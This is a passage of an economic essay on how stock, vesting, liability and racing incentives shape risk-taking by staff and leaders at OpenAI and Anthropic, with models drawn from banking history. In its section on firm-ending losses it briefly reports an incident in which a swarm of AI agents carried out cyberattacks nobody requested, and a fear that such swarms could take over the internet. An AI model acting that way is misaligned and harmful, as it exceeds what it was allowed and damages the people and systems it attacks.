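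In August 2026, OpenAI spent about $7 billion of its own money buying shares from current and former staff, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Outside investors had supplied the cash in earlier sales. The buyback reduced the sellers' exposure to a failure of the company, but it also used up money that could have helped the company survive. The amount was small compared with the $122 billion OpenAI had raised in March.

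Anthropic's staff were less eager to sell. According to the same report, in a tender offer earlier in 2026 they sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion of shares that investors wanted to buy, possibly because they expected a better price after the listing. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) estimates that staff of the two companies had cashed out $14 billion by June.

When Anthropic listed in November, its 5,300 employees held stock worth an estimated $232 billion, or $44 million each on average (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). Early hires have so much that the average overstates what a typical employee has. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) includes an estimate that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million and about 600 have more than $100 million. A typical employee therefore probably has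 about $10 million, some of which they may not have earned yet.

Much of this stock is in options, but they do little to encourage gambling because they now behave almost exactly like shares, as Musk's options on SpaceX do. Staff held about 1.8 billion options with an average strike price of $2.91, and the offer price was more than 28 times that.

### Vesting, unsold shares and cash

Technology companies usually grant stock that vests over several years, so employees earn it gradually by staying. Suppose someone receives a grant worth $4 million that vests evenly over four years. After two years, they own half and would give up the other $2 million by leaving. If the share price has tripled, leaving costs them $6 million. Unvested stock therefore discourages people from resigning or doing anything that might get them fired.

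Employees keep their vested shares if they leave, but the value of those shares rises and falls with the company. Holding them gives an employee reason both to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company and to oppose an expensive delay, and selling them weakens both reasons.

Suppose an employee has $10 million in vested shares and $500,000 in savings, and is the only person who knows about a fault in a new model. Reporting it would delay the release and cut the share price by 10 percent. If the employee says nothing, there is a 5 percent chance that the fault will destroy the company. With logarithmic utility, the employee is better off financially reporting the fault, which leaves $9.5 million, than staying silent, which is worth as much to them as having about $9 million for certain.

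Now suppose the employee had already sold half the shares. Reporting would leave the employee with $10 million, and staying silent would be as good as having about $10.2 million. Silence is now the better choice financially, but by less than $200,000, which a conscientious employee with more than $10 million can easily afford to give up. Selling shares makes an employee less afraid of the company's collapse, but it also makes it easier to object or resign.

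Anthropic's staff could not sell all their stock at once. Fore reports that employees who aren't founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first trading day and another 35 percent after the company announces its 2026 results. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that directors, officers, and current and former staff, excluding the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth $26 billion at the offer price. The company releases the remaining shares in stages over about a year.

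Staff who plan to sell on those dates have a reason to want bad news to come later. A safety problem that becomes public in January could cost them much more than the same problem a year later. Bebchuk and colleagues described the same incentive at Bear Stearns and Lehman, but here it applies to thousands of people, most of whom have little influence on when the company announces anything.

### The OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023

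On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board gave staff almost no details. It also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, so its duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to shareholders.

By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new AI lab. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman and now said he regretted it. The signers complained that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission."

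Altman was back within five days. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

OpenAI's staff had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. If Altman and many of the researchers had left, the investors would probably have withdrawn or paid much less. The sale went ahead about three months after he returned.

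But moving to Microsoft would have made OpenAI's shares nearly worthless too. For someone who cared only about the shares, threatening to leave made sense as a way to get Altman back, as long as nobody had to carry out the threat. Microsoft made the threat more believable by promising to match the pay of anyone who came.

Staff also had good reasons to sign that were unrelated to the sale. They had seen their chief executive dismissed without a proper explanation, many of them admired him, and they wanted to keep working together. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in a 2024 podcast interview that staff had been led to believe that either Altman would return immediately or the company would be destroyed. She thought some wanted the money from the share sale, others loved their team or their work, and some were afraid of what Altman would do if they opposed him.

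The number of signatures overstates how much the staff agreed. Once most of them had signed, an employee who thought the board was right could not save the company by refusing, and would only have stood out and perhaps lost their place at the new lab. When people copy one another, as the managers do in Scharfstein and Stein's model, their choices reveal little about what each of them thinks.

If money had been the main motive, staff with a lot of stock should have been keener to sign the letter than recent hires. This is hard to test because nearly everyone signed. One employee told Business Insider that a group of longtime staff with a lot of equity had drafted the letter and phoned colleagues late at night to ask them to sign. This suggests that money may have mattered more to the organizers than to the people who signed later. But the longtime staff had also worked with Altman the longest,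 so loyalty would also explain why they organized the letter.

Whatever their motives, the staff were protecting the company from directors who were willing to see it destroyed, rather than gambling with it themselves. Protecting the company would be good for safety if its survival and the public's safety required the same decisions, but the board's remark about the mission suggests that the directors thought the two might require different ones.

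Anthropic says that employees other than the founders receive a special class of stock that brings no money and carries votes only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. If the trust tried to impose a very expensive safety decision, the founders and employees could overrule it, and unlike the trustees, they would have billions of dollars at stake.

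### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. OpenAI's documents also let it exclude former staff from tender offers, which could leave them with stock they had no practical way to sell.

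Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned that spring because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign, although he expected this to cost his family about 85 percent of its wealth.

Altman apologized. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the promise.

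OpenAI may never have used the power, but the threat alone could keep people silent. It was most serious for people with valuable stock and little cash. It would have mattered much less to someone who had sold most of their shares, which is another way tender offers can make staff more independent.

OpenAI still gave current staff better terms afterward. In its tender offer at the end of 2024, eligible current employees could each sell up to $10 million of stock, while former employees were guaranteed the chance to sell only $2 million, according to Fortune (2024). The lower guarantee applied to former staff in general rather than to critics, but it gave employees who wanted cash a reason to stay until the next sale.

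### Should the people who judge safety hold shares?

Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, argued in 2024 that AI companies should pay risk evaluators in cash rather than stock. Risk evaluators help decide whether a new model is safe to build or release. Nearly all of them could lose a great deal of money by warning that a model is unsafe, because their stock would probably fall if the company stopped releasing models.

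A study of accounting fraud gives this argument some support. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found that American companies granted ordinary staff more stock options while misreporting their finances. Those that granted more were less likely to face whistleblower allegations. The companies were not a random sample, and an employee who reports fraud is usually more certain of the facts than one who thinks a model might be dangerous.

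The main objection to Scholl's proposal is that a warning is more convincing when the person giving it stands to lose money. An evaluator who holds the same stock as everyone else can tell colleagues that they should delay even though they will all lose money. Evaluators who are paid differently might also start to look like outsiders, which might make them easier to ignore.

Suppose evaluators examine 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous. Evaluators paid in cash lose nothing by warning, so they warn about 90 percent of the dangerous models and 20 percent of the safe ones. Evaluators paid in shares warn only when they are very sure, so they warn about 60 percent of the dangerous models and 5 percent of the safe ones.

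| | Evaluators paid in cash | Evaluators paid in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models with a warning | 90 | 60 |
| Dangerous models without a warning | 10 | 40 |
| Safe models with a warning | 180 | 45 |
| Chance that a warning is right | 33 percent | 57 percent |

With these invented numbers, the critics are right that a warning from a shareholder is more convincing. But evaluators who hold shares also miss four times as many dangerous models, so shares are the better choice only if the company would ignore warnings from evaluators without them. One critic who set out the objection similarly said that much depends on whether evaluators fail to warn or companies fail to listen, but still preferred cash. Scholl's supporters add that a company should decide in advance what test results will stop a release, so that the decision doesn't depend on how much the evaluator has sacrificed.

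Cost is a weaker objection. One estimate during the 2024 debate was that paying a thousand technical staff in cash instead of stock would cost an extra $600 million a year. But evaluators are a small part of the workforce. If they made up 2 percent of OpenAI's staff and received average stock pay, replacing that stock with cash would have cost about $120 million in 2025. Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder, because the executives who make the final decision usually have the most stock.

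Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, had to decide whether to take equity when he joined Anthropic to work on Claude's character. When Scholl asked why he felt comfortable taking it, Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, and that a decision such as dropping out of the AI race could cost shareholders a lot of money. He still planned to accept the stock for the time being. He wanted to be able to give money away, but also mentioned his family and his freedom to choose other work later. He said he would try to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave Anthropic or see its stock fall, and that he might give up the stock if his role changed.

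Carlsmith also doubted that paying staff in cash would remove the problem. Someone with a good salary may keep quiet to avoid annoying the people who pay it. And if safety staff were expected to refuse stock without extra cash to replace it, talented people might choose to work on making models more powerful instead.

Another Anthropic employee thought the stock hardly affected their own decisions. They saw a bigger danger in having a secure, prestigious job and friends who all work in the same field. A skeptic replied that people don't always notice what influences them. Both could be right. Social pressure may well matter more than money, but a company can change how it pays its employees more easily than it can change who their friends are.

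Staff who promise to give their stock away still have a conflict of interest. Anthropic matches donations of stock, and according to one employee, it adds three dollars for every dollar that early staff give, on up to half of their equity. An early employee with $10 million in stock could therefore direct $20 million to charity by giving half of it. If the share price fell by half, the charities would get $10 million less. The employee might mind this more than a personal loss, and would find it easier to feel justified in a decision that kept the price up.

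### The 2026 resignations

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before the listing. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left that company and called its culture "broken." OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies.

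A resignation is better evidence of someone's beliefs when it costs them more money. How much Coxon and Robinson gave up depends on how much of their stock had vested, since people who leave normally keep vested stock. Even an expensive resignation proves only that the person is sincere, and colleagues who saw the same evidence may have sincerely reached a different conclusion.

Employees who stay at an AI company do not necessarily think the risk is small. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed while giving a personal estimate of more than 10 percent for the chance of human extinction within a decade, though he considered current models low-risk. Someone with his views might stay because they think they can reduce the danger from inside, while someone else might stay for $5 million of unvested stock, and an outsider could not tell which motive applied.

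Departures also change the average opinion of the remaining staff. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff. Eighty of them think there is a 2 percent chance that its next model will cause a disaster, and the other 20 think the chance is 20 percent. The average is 5.6 percent. If 10 of the worried 20 resign, the average falls to 4 percent, although nobody has changed their mind and the model is just as dangerous. The company also has half as many worried people to argue against releasing it.

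Staff who follow Bengio's advice to leave can speak more freely, and the company loses their skills and some of its credibility. But if only the most worried people follow it, the company may find it easier to take the risks that made them leave, which is a serious cost of the advice. The advice would work better if so many people left that the company had to slow down. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in large numbers in 2023, though for a different reason.

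As staff sell their shares, their reasons for staying should become easier to infer. Someone with $10 million in the bank and little unvested stock can afford to resign, so if they stay, it is probably because they like the work, want the status or believe they are doing some good. Their resignation would also be weaker evidence of strong beliefs, because they would give up less money. If safety staff left much more often than engineers with similar amounts of cash and unvested stock, that would be more informative than any single resignation.

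## Do these incentives still work if failure could kill the leaders too?

Stock options and limited liability can still encourage executives to take risks that could end their company. They explain much less about why leaders would risk a catastrophe that kills them too, because very rich people gain little from more money and would lose everything else. Leaders might still accept a serious risk of death if they hope AI will lengthen their lives, expect a rival to build it anyway, or think their own company can make the danger small. Fear of rivals and confidence in their own company, taken together, probably best fit what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic said in late 2026.

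### The objection from shared death

In all the earlier gambles, there was a limit to how much the leaders could lose. Even Richard Fuld kept the half a billion dollars he had taken out of Lehman. But a leader who dies in a catastrophe loses any money they had put aside, along with their family, their friends and anyone who might have remembered them. No sane person would trade all that for a higher share price, so the leaders of AI companies should be at least as careful about catastrophes as everyone else.

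AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) rejects the argument that almost nobody would want to deploy an AI system that posed a substantial risk to humanity's existence. A similar argument is that AI leaders would stop building more powerful models if the danger were serious, because it would threaten them too, and so it is reassuring that they continue.

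### When the company fails but its leaders survive

The objection doesn't apply to firm-ending losses, such as those from a lawsuit, a government ban or a ruinous accident.

The company also has a limit on what it can lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that might cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident with a $100,000 liability as if it would cost $30,000. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and might spend too little on making it safe.

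Suppose the plant has a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost $2 billion, and equipment costing $800,000 would halve that chance. On average, the equipment would prevent $10 million of harm but save the utility only $500,000, because the utility can't pay more than the $100 million it has. If the law makes the utility liable for any accident, it won't buy the equipment.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe if the law makes firms pay only when they have been negligent. A court might decide that a careful utility would have bought the equipment. Buying it would then cut the utility's expected payment from $1 million to nothing, so the utility would spend the $800,000. If the equipment cost $2 million, the utility wouldn't buy it under either rule, although the equipment would prevent $10 million of harm. The negligence rule also requires a court to know what reasonable care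 is, which is harder for a new kind of AI model than for a power plant.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a possible AI accident of this kind. Earlier that year, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Damage on that scale would bankrupt most AI companies but wouldn't kill their leaders, so the earlier findings about pay and outside wealth still apply.

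### How much risk of death is money worth?

People accept small risks of death for money, for example when they take a dangerous job because it pays more. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a typical American estimate of about $10 million for the value of a 40-year-old's life. This means that such a person would accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying for about $1,000, not that they would accept certain death for $10 million.

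Jones built a simple model to ask how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for the economic growth that AI might bring. The same model can show how much risk one person would accept for more money. It gives death a value of 0 and the life of an average American a value of 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. The highest risk worth accepting is

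1 − (value of life now / value of life after the gain)

The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Let c be a person's consumption as a multiple of the average. With logarithmic utility, the value of life is 6 + ln(c). With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of two, as in Hall and Woodward's study of founders, it is 7 − 1/c, which can never exceed 7. Jones's formulas give these limits on the risk of death that a person would accept in order to double their consumption:

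| Consumption now | Logarithmic utility | Coefficient of two |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10.4 percent | 7.7 percent |
| 10 times the average | 7.7 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 1,000 times the average | 5.1 percent | 0.007 percent |

Someone with several billion dollars can afford to spend about $40 million a year, a thousand times the average. With a risk-aversion coefficient of two, this person's life has a value of 6.999 out of a possible 7, so they would accept at most a 1 in 7,000 chance of death in exchange for unlimited money. Their wealth makes them more careful about catastrophes that could kill them, but less afraid of a loss that would end the firm.

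The stronger aversion seems more realistic. With logarithmic utility, people would accept any risk short of certain death for unlimited consumption, which Jones finds unappealing. Altman's remark that there is nothing more he wants to buy also suggests that extra money means little to him. But nobody knows exactly how billionaires value their next billion, and the results in the table depend heavily on that value.

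The choice of utility function matters just as much for society as a whole. In one of Jones's examples, AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year, with a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. With logarithmic utility, society should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, because people would be about 55 times richer if they survived. With a risk-aversion coefficient of two, it should stop after four and a half years and accept only a 4 percent chance. If the danger is 2 percent a year instead, society shouldn't start in either case.

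A leader's plan to donate their fortune is a weak reason to accept the risk, because a catastrophe would also kill the people the money was supposed to help.

If aversion is strong, money alone explains little about why an already rich leader would accept a substantial risk of death. It could explain more about staff, because an employee who consumes ten times as much as the average person would accept about 100 times as much risk as the billionaire.

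### One decision at a time

Leaders rarely face a single choice between getting rich and staying alive. AI Impacts describes someone deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet. They think there is only a 1 percent chance that it is the dangerous one, and cancelling the project would badly damage their career. If they value humanity's future as much as ten careers, a 1 percent chance of losing it matters only as much as a tenth of a career, so they go ahead.

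That calculation should also include the leader's own death. If leaders value their own life and humanity's future together at 200 times their career, a 1 percent risk is an expected loss of two careers, and they should stop. If they value them at 50 times their career, the expected loss is half a career, and they should go ahead. They might then do the same with the next model. After ten such decisions, the total risk would be almost 10 percent, although they never agreed to a risk that large.

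AI Impacts also points out that most of the harm of extinction falls on other people, so anyone who acts for private gain will take more risk than is good for society, even though they would die too. Jones's formulas would give an average leader and an average member of the public the same limit on acceptable risk if both doubled their consumption. But the leader of an AI company usually gains far more than the public. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more.

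AI Impacts adds that the harm might take decades to arrive, by which time an older leader might already be dead. But current worries inside the companies are about shorter periods. Amodei wrote about the next 6 to 12 months, and Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction covers only the next decade.

### The hope of a longer life

Billionaires can't already buy the longer life that AI might offer. Jones also considered AI that halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With a coefficient of two, the acceptable risk of extinction rises from 4.9 percent for fast growth alone to 29 percent when people also live longer. By the same equations, it rises from about 0.005 percent to 25 percent for someone who already consumes 1,000 times as much as the average person.

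Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, goes much further. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for early work on the dangers of AI, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. Superintelligent AI might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that death rate people would live about 1,400 years on average. Launching it would raise life expectancy if

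(1 − chance that it kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any chance below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

These limits are too high for most people's actual preferences. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. The calculation also counts only people alive today. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that people also want other things, such as for the world not to end. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, calls the paper's position abhorrent (*Full speed ahead*).

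The 97 percent limit also compares launching now with never launching, but a leader can usually wait. Suppose a launch today has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and the leader cares only about living to enjoy the benefits. A healthy leader with a 0.3 percent chance of dying in the next year should wait if another year of safety work would cut the danger to 9.7 percent. A leader with a 20 percent chance of dying that year shouldn't wait even if the work would remove the danger. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is often to reach the necessary technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it fully.

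The hope of a longer life therefore gives a healthy leader good reason to build AI eventually, but not to cut corners. That hope seems to matter to Amodei, who began his career as a biologist. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. But he also thinks that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, and he wants to slow down to allow time for it. Clark (2026), another Anthropic founder, summarized Bostrom's paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, so he knows the argument, though he may not accept it.

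### If someone else would build it anyway

A leader who expects a rival to build the same AI may think that stopping would not make anyone safer. Suppose a leader believes their company's AI would have a 15 percent chance of killing everyone, and a rival's would have a 20 percent chance. If the rival will build it unless the leader gets there first, going ahead reduces the leader's own chance of dying from 20 to 15 percent. Even a leader who owned no shares could therefore want to build it.

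This reasoning holds only if building the AI first stops the rival from building its own. If both companies build their AI and the dangers are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 32 percent. The rival's leader may also believe their own company is safer, and the two leaders can't both be right.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

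Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team, including the one that caused it. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. When e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the n teams knows how capable it is. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit of safety it gives up. An extra win is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins become less safe. The gain and loss balance when

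s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, and μ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and there is a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent. Nobody profits from a disaster in this model, yet the teams cause one most of the time.

The fear of death still matters, because it should make e smaller. Most people would much rather live in a world where a rival got rich than die. If e is 0.1 and μ is 1, even ten teams would take every precaution. The race becomes dangerous when skipping precautions helps a lot or when leaders think a rival's success would be terrible. The second condition may apply to Amodei, who writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

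### High danger overall, low danger from us

Leaders might also keep going because they think the risk is tiny. But a very rich, strongly risk-averse leader would need to be sure that the chance of death was below about 1 in 14,000 before accepting it for money. Nobody can estimate the danger of a new kind of AI that precisely, and the leaders describe the risks as serious.

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is about 1,400 times the risk that the billionaire in the table would accept to double their money. Hubinger doesn't control Anthropic's decisions, so we can't infer its founders' beliefs from his estimate. But they very likely know that a senior colleague thinks the danger is this high.

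His estimate is of the total risk of extinction, and Anthropic's decisions may account for only part of it. Someone could think the total is 10 percent, that most of the danger comes from other companies, and that Anthropic reduces it. Amodei seems to hold something like this view. He says the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

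The prospect of dying in a catastrophe doesn't deter a leader who thinks their own work makes one less likely. Such a leader can be very worried about AI and still feel comfortable building it. They may also be overconfident, as founders often are about their own companies.

### What the calls for shared limits suggest

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together. Altman and Musk both responded favorably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On November 30, Altman and Brockman asked companies to agree on how much smarter than people AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin,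 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

If leaders feared their rivals, they would ask for limits on everyone and keep building until they got them. They would have no safety reason to ask if they thought the danger was negligible. Amodei keeps building and considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, but he wants governments to set speed limits. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports figures such as how much of the company's research AI performs and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic expects these figures to change if companies coordinate, which suggests that competition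 affects how it works now.

In the racing model, a frightened competitor has a reason to want a safety agreement and a reason to break it. With two teams, and μ and e equal to 1, each team gets an average payoff of 0.25 from the race. If both kept an agreement to take every precaution, each would get 0.5. But a team that secretly cut its safety to 0.75 while the other kept the agreement would get about 0.54.

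Sharing information could help or hurt. In the same example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, before choosing how careful to be. But an agreement needs a shared measure of progress. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded to Pachocki by publishing the company's figures for how well its models predict text, and offered to work on shared measures (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan also warned that a limit based on this measure would have drawbacks, partly because it doesn't reflect the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

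The calls for a slowdown could also be self-interested. Karpf points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to list its shares. A competitor well ahead often gains by playing safe, and a shared limit could protect its lead. Amodei wrote that coordination would let companies take time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage. The wish to protect a lead explains OpenAI's support less well, since Karpf thought OpenAI was losing to Anthropic, but limits might also protect both companies from newer rivals.

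Asking for limits also requires little sacrifice until someone imposes them. Amodei did commit Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whether or not its rivals followed. That is more convincing than a proposal, but it doesn't by itself slow the company down. A leader who delayed a profitable model while rivals released theirs would give much stronger evidence that they put safety first.

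The calls are therefore evidence that these leaders don't think AI is harmless, but weaker evidence of whether they want safety more than money. If every major company accepted a limit that outsiders could check, leaders could no longer say that a rival would build the AI anyway. Anyone who still wanted to go faster would have to think the danger was small or want the rewards enough to risk dying for them.

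## What has been tried to make leaders bear the losses, and does it work?

Making bank presidents personally liable reduced risk-taking in nineteenth-century New England, and executives with large pensions tend to run safer firms. Rules that delay or take back bankers' bonuses have had weaker effects, partly because banks changed the rest of their pay. These remedies can discourage risks that would destroy the firm, but they add no deterrent against a catastrophe, because the leader would lose everything in one anyway. A remedy for catastrophes has to reduce the gain from taking the risk, charge for the danger in advance, or let someone else stop the project.

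### Making leaders personally liable

Most American bank shareholders in the late nineteenth century faced double liability. If a bank couldn't repay its creditors, a federal official could take more assets from the shareholders, up to the amount originally paid in for their shares. Bank presidents owned a large fraction of the shares, so they had a lot to lose.

In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) used changes in marriage law to test whether bearing losses made bank presidents more careful. Under the old common law, a woman's property passed to her husband when she married, so his bank's creditors could reach it. In the 1840s, New England states began letting newly married women keep their own property. A president who had married before his state's law changed had the whole family's wealth at stake, while one who married afterward could not lose what belonged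 to his wife.

Suppose a president owned $20,000 of bank shares and $5,000 of other assets, and his wife had $30,000. If the bank failed, he would lose the shares and owe up to another $20,000. If he owed the full amount, the family would keep $15,000 under the old law. Under the new one, the creditors could take only his $5,000, and the family would keep his wife's $30,000.

Between 1867 and 1880, banks whose presidents had married under the new laws borrowed more, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The differences were largest where the law had reduced the president's liability most.

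Because states passed the laws at different times and bankers married at different ages, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2019) could control for a president's state, age and age at first marriage, as they explain in an earlier summary. This makes it unlikely that the findings simply reflect younger presidents being bolder. Depositors had no insurance, so they had good reason to watch their banks closely, yet the president's personal liability still mattered.

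More careful banks might have refused to lend for good but risky projects. Koudijs and colleagues looked for this effect among about 1,000 manufacturers from the 1870 census. Firms were more likely to use steam power, which was expensive to install, in counties with more bank capital. It made no difference whether the presidents managing that capital had married before or after the law. This evidence is reassuring, but it covers only one technology and existing firms. Personal liability could discourage people from founding companies at all, especially if Hall and Woodward are right that a cautious person gains almost nothing from founding a venture-backed startup.

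At an AI company, double liability would put at risk the money a leader had taken out before a collapse. A leader with $10 billion in shares and $2 billion in cash could lose both. But leaders could avoid this by putting assets in a relative's name or, unless the rule also covered recent sellers, by selling their remaining shares. Leaders also can't pay more than they have, so the rule would cover only a small part of the losses from a very large accident.

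### Paying leaders like lenders

A firm can also give its leaders a reason to fear failure by owing them money, which economists call inside debt. A pension or deferred pay is usually a promise of a fixed sum later, and if the firm fails, the executive has to claim that money alongside the firm's other unsecured creditors.

Jensen and Meckling noted that a manager who holds a firm's debt and shares in the same proportions as the firm issued them has no reason to shift risk onto lenders. The earlier firm was worth 100, owed 60, and could take a gamble that would leave it worth 160 or nothing. For a leader with 1 percent of the shares, the gamble raises the average value of that stake from 0.4 to 0.5. A leader who also holds 1 percent of the debt would refuse the gamble, because it lowers the average value of the combined stake from 1 to 0.8.

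*Pay Me Later* (Sundaram and Yermack, 2005) studied pensions at 237 of the largest American companies from 1996 to 2002. General Electric owed its chief executive, Jack Welch, $170 million in pension and deferred pay when he retired, though he had far more in shares and options. Only 7 percent of chief executives aged 51 to 55 had a higher ratio of debt to equity in their own holdings than their company had, compared with 22 percent of those aged 61 to 65.

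Sundaram and Yermack also estimated how many standard deviations a company's value would have to fall before it defaulted. When the chief executive's ratio was higher than the company's, the fall would have to be 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations larger. But pensions grow over long careers, so these companies may be safer because their leaders are older or their businesses are steadier.

The 2008 crisis provides a better test, because few bankers saw it coming. *Inside Debt and Bank Risk* (van Bekkum, 2016) studied 319 American banks and measured inside debt as what each bank owed its chief executive and finance chief at the end of 2006, relative to their shares and options. Banks with more inside debt lost less of their market value between July 2007 and March 2009 and were less likely to come close to failure. They had relied less on short-term borrowing and had fewer bad property loans. They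 had also gained less before the crisis, which suggests that caution reduced their gains. Cautious executives may have chosen banks with good pensions, but a statistical method meant to separate cause from effect gave similar results.

Edmans and Liu (2011) argue in *Inside Debt* that paying leaders in the same mix of debt and shares as the firm's own is usually a mistake, because leaders generally need more equity than that to make them work hard. More debt can be better when bankruptcy is likely, or when the leader's work affects how much lenders would recover. Edmans and Liu also prefer debt to a bonus that the firm pays only if it stays solvent. Once failure looks certain, the leader has lost the bonus and no longer cares whether lenders get back 80 cents on the dollar or nothing. In a post on the paper (Small, 2010), Edmans and Liu mention that the insurer AIG had recently tied executives'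 pay to the value of its debt.

Inside debt, the money a company owes its own leaders, could matter in a very large AI accident. Suppose a company with assets of 100 owes 20 to its lenders and leaders, and accident victims win claims of 100 that rank equally with those debts. Every creditor gets about 83 cents on the dollar. If the victims' claims are 1,000, every creditor gets less than 10 cents. The shares are worthless in both cases, so inside debt, unlike shares, gives leaders a financial reason to contain the accident.

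Debt-like pay, known as inside debt, gives leaders no reason to avoid excessive risk if they can escape the exposure. *Abandon ship* presents evidence that managers of American companies loosen the link between their inside debt and the company's shares in bad times, and that those who do so take more risk. In a model by Colonnello, Curatola and Xia, managers can instead tie this pay to the share price, which makes it less like debt and less effective against excessive risk. Shareholders may also respond to compulsory debt-like pay by making bonuses more convex, which increases the reward for taking risks.

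### Delaying bonuses and taking them back

A bank that pays a bonus immediately rewards a gamble before anyone knows its outcome. Since the 2008 crisis, British rules have made banks withhold part of the bonuses of staff who could endanger the bank. The bank can cancel the withheld part if serious losses or misconduct come to light, and in some cases claw back money it has already paid.

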